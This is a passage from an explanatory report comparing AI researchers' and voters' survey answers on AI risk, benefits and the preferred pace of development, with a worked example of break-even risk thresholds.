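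The closest match among researchers is AAAI's question, in which only a minority supported halting AGI research until such systems can be fully controlled. The gap between that minority and the 82% of voters doesn't by itself show that researchers are far more willing to take risks, because the questions differed. AAAI asked about stopping research, while voters only had to say what companies should do, with no mention of cost or enforcement. Many of the researchers who opposed a halt thought it would be unenforceable.

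For a direct comparison, both groups would have to name the highest probability of extinction they would accept, in answer to the same question.

### What might explain the gap

Wording explains much of the difference between separate surveys. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The poll offered only these two options, so voters who liked the current pace had to choose one of them, and "careful" is an appealing word. The 42-point swing in support for a ban is another reason for caution about wording, since those answers came from the same voters in the same survey.

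But wording can't explain the gap in the 2023 study, because experts and voters answered the same question. The most convincing explanation for that gap seems to be that the two groups differ in how much benefit they expect from AI, because this difference appears in every study here that measured benefits and is often very large. It would also lead them to prefer different speeds of AI development even if they feared a catastrophe equally.

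Suppose a researcher and a voter both treat catastrophe as a loss of 9. The researcher values success at 1, and the voter, who expects less from AI, values it at 0.3. The researcher's break-even probability is 10% (1 ÷ 10), and the voter's is about 3% (0.3 ÷ 9.3). If a slowdown would lose a tenth of the benefits, the researcher should want one only if it cuts the risk by more than one percentage point. For the voter, a third of a point is enough. If both think a slowdown would cut the risk by half a point, only the voter should want one, even though they agree about the danger.

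Differences in knowledge may explain some of this. Someone who works on protein folding has seen benefits of AI that a person who mostly uses it in customer-service chats hasn't. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) reports that researchers tend to favour a similar explanation, a "deficit model" of the public in which people worry about a technology because they don't understand it. O'Donovan and colleagues call that explanation flawed, based on research into public mistrust of other technologies.

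There are reasons to doubt that knowledge makes people less worried in the case of AI, too. In ESPAI, the researchers who had thought most about extinction-level risks gave higher estimates of them than other researchers did. Researchers also can't tell from knowing how a neural network works whether a truck driver will find another job.

Ron Theusch, who drives trucks in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own. Researchers have salaries and careers that depend on AI going ahead. Researchers and members of the public like Theusch both have a personal stake in AI, and both may be judging their own prospects correctly.

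The evidence is mixed on whether researchers in industry are more relaxed about AI's risks than academics, as we would expect if money were the main influence on their views. In the UCL survey, researchers at companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But their views on training data were close to those of academics, even though stricter rules would cost their employers money. In ESPAI, the two groups gave the same median estimate of extinction-level risk. Self-interest also doesn't easily explain why two-thirds of the UCL sample agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects.

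Comparing industry with academia can't reveal self-selection bias, because both groups chose to work on AI. Even if researchers are honest, well informed and unmoved by money, they could still be more hopeful about AI than a random sample of people with the same knowledge.

Distrust of the government and AI companies may give the public another reason to want AI to advance more slowly. The University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* reports that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and 59% have little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither political party to do a good job on AI.

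Still, it isn't clear that researchers are more trusting than the public. In the 2023 study, most experts and most voters wanted international bodies to manage the risks from AI. About 26% of voters would leave the job to technology companies, compared with about 15% of experts, even though the voters wanted slower progress than the experts did.
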